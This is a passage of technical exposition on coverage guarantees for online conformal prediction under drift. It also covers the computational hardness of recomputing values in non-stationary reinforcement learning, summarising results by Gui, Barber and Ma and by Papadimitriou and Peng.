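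*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods. An earlier result of this kind by Gibbs and Candès assumed that the amount of shift was known, the data came from a hidden Markov model and the prediction model was never refitted. The newer method needs none of these assumptions and adapts as the size of the shift changes. Its bound still describes an average over the period, and it can be turned into a bound on coverage only if the miss probability changes smoothly with $\alpha_t$.

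Strict control of the long-run rate can make individual predictions worse. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study methods that must keep the average miss rate within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on every possible sequence. They ask how accurate such a method can be at each step if the data turn out to have no drift. The smallest total error over $T$ steps that it can guarantee is of order

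$$T^{\max\{1/2,\,\beta\}}.$$

Ordinary conformal prediction has an error of order $\sqrt T$ on such data, so the long-run guarantee worsens the rate only when $\beta>1/2$. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size satisfies the strictest condition, $\beta=1$, under which the average error per step does not tend to zero.

Even a perfect method has lucky and unlucky runs. With a target miss rate of 10%, it would miss about 1,000 times in 10,000 steps, give or take 30. A method that has to stay within a few misses of 1,000 must make its prediction sets too large after bad luck and too small after good luck.

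Deliberately making sets too small doesn't help a safety engineer. Gui and colleagues also analyse separate limits for too many and too few misses, and find that the looser of the two determines the rate. An engineer can therefore strictly limit excess misses and set no limit on too few without worsening the order of the error. This still doesn't guarantee coverage at each step under drift. Gui and colleagues note that such a guarantee requires assumptions about the data.

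### Recomputing values after a small change

Even if the owner knew exactly how the machine had changed, the verifier or planner would still have to update its calculations. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, study how much computing time this takes. In their problem, the algorithm receives every change in full, so it has nothing to estimate. A change can be as small as moving probability from one next state to another for one action in one state.

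They prove that, in the worst case, keeping even a rough estimate of the best achievable reward up to date takes time of order

$$(SAH)^{1-o(1)}$$

per update on average, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that tends to zero as the problem grows. This is nearly proportional to the number of states. A faster algorithm couldn't even reliably tell whether the best policy ever earns at least $H/4$ or always earns at most $H/100$. The same limit applies to keeping a nearly optimal policy.

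The proof relies on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that, roughly, no algorithm for the general problem of satisfying logical conditions is much faster than trying every combination. If it holds, it is slow to search two large collections of sets for a set in the first that contains a set in the second.

Papadimitriou and Peng build this search into an MDP. The agent chooses a set from the first collection, moves to a random element of it, and gets a reward if that element also belongs to a target set from the second collection. The best achievable reward is therefore high if one of the agent's sets contains the whole target. Changing a few transitions replaces the target with the next one. With $n$ sets in each collection, $n$ replacements are enough to check all $n^2$ pairs, so an algorithm that handled each replacement quickly would solve the search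 too quickly. The full construction repeats the choice in several layers to make the difference in reward large.

For the larger cutting machine, $SAH$ is only 1,000 and a computer can recalculate everything in a fraction of a second, so the shortage of data is a much more serious obstacle. For the robot with 10²⁰ states, no computer could do even one such update. Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture that a similar limit holds for learners that describe states by features, but they leave the question open.

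An added action is easier to handle than a changed one. Adding an action cannot lower the best achievable reward, so an algorithm can wait until the increase is large enough to matter before updating the values of earlier states. Papadimitriou and Peng give a method that keeps the value accurate to within $\epsilon$ in time of order $H^5/\epsilon^3$ per added action, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. For $H = 20$ steps and $\epsilon = 1$ unit of reward, this is about three million operations, so the method saves time only in large problems.

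Papadimitriou and Peng conclude from the result on changed transitions that restarting from scratch may be better than updating after each change. They suggest exploring further after a change and restarting when that exploration brings diminishing returns.

The theorem concerns the best policy, not the safety of a fixed one. To check that a fixed policy is still safe, the verifier can often use the margin instead of recalculating. If the owner knows the size of each change, the verifier can add it to the model's error and keep the certificate until the sum reaches 0.002. This takes almost no computing time, but it treats every change as harmful, including repairs.
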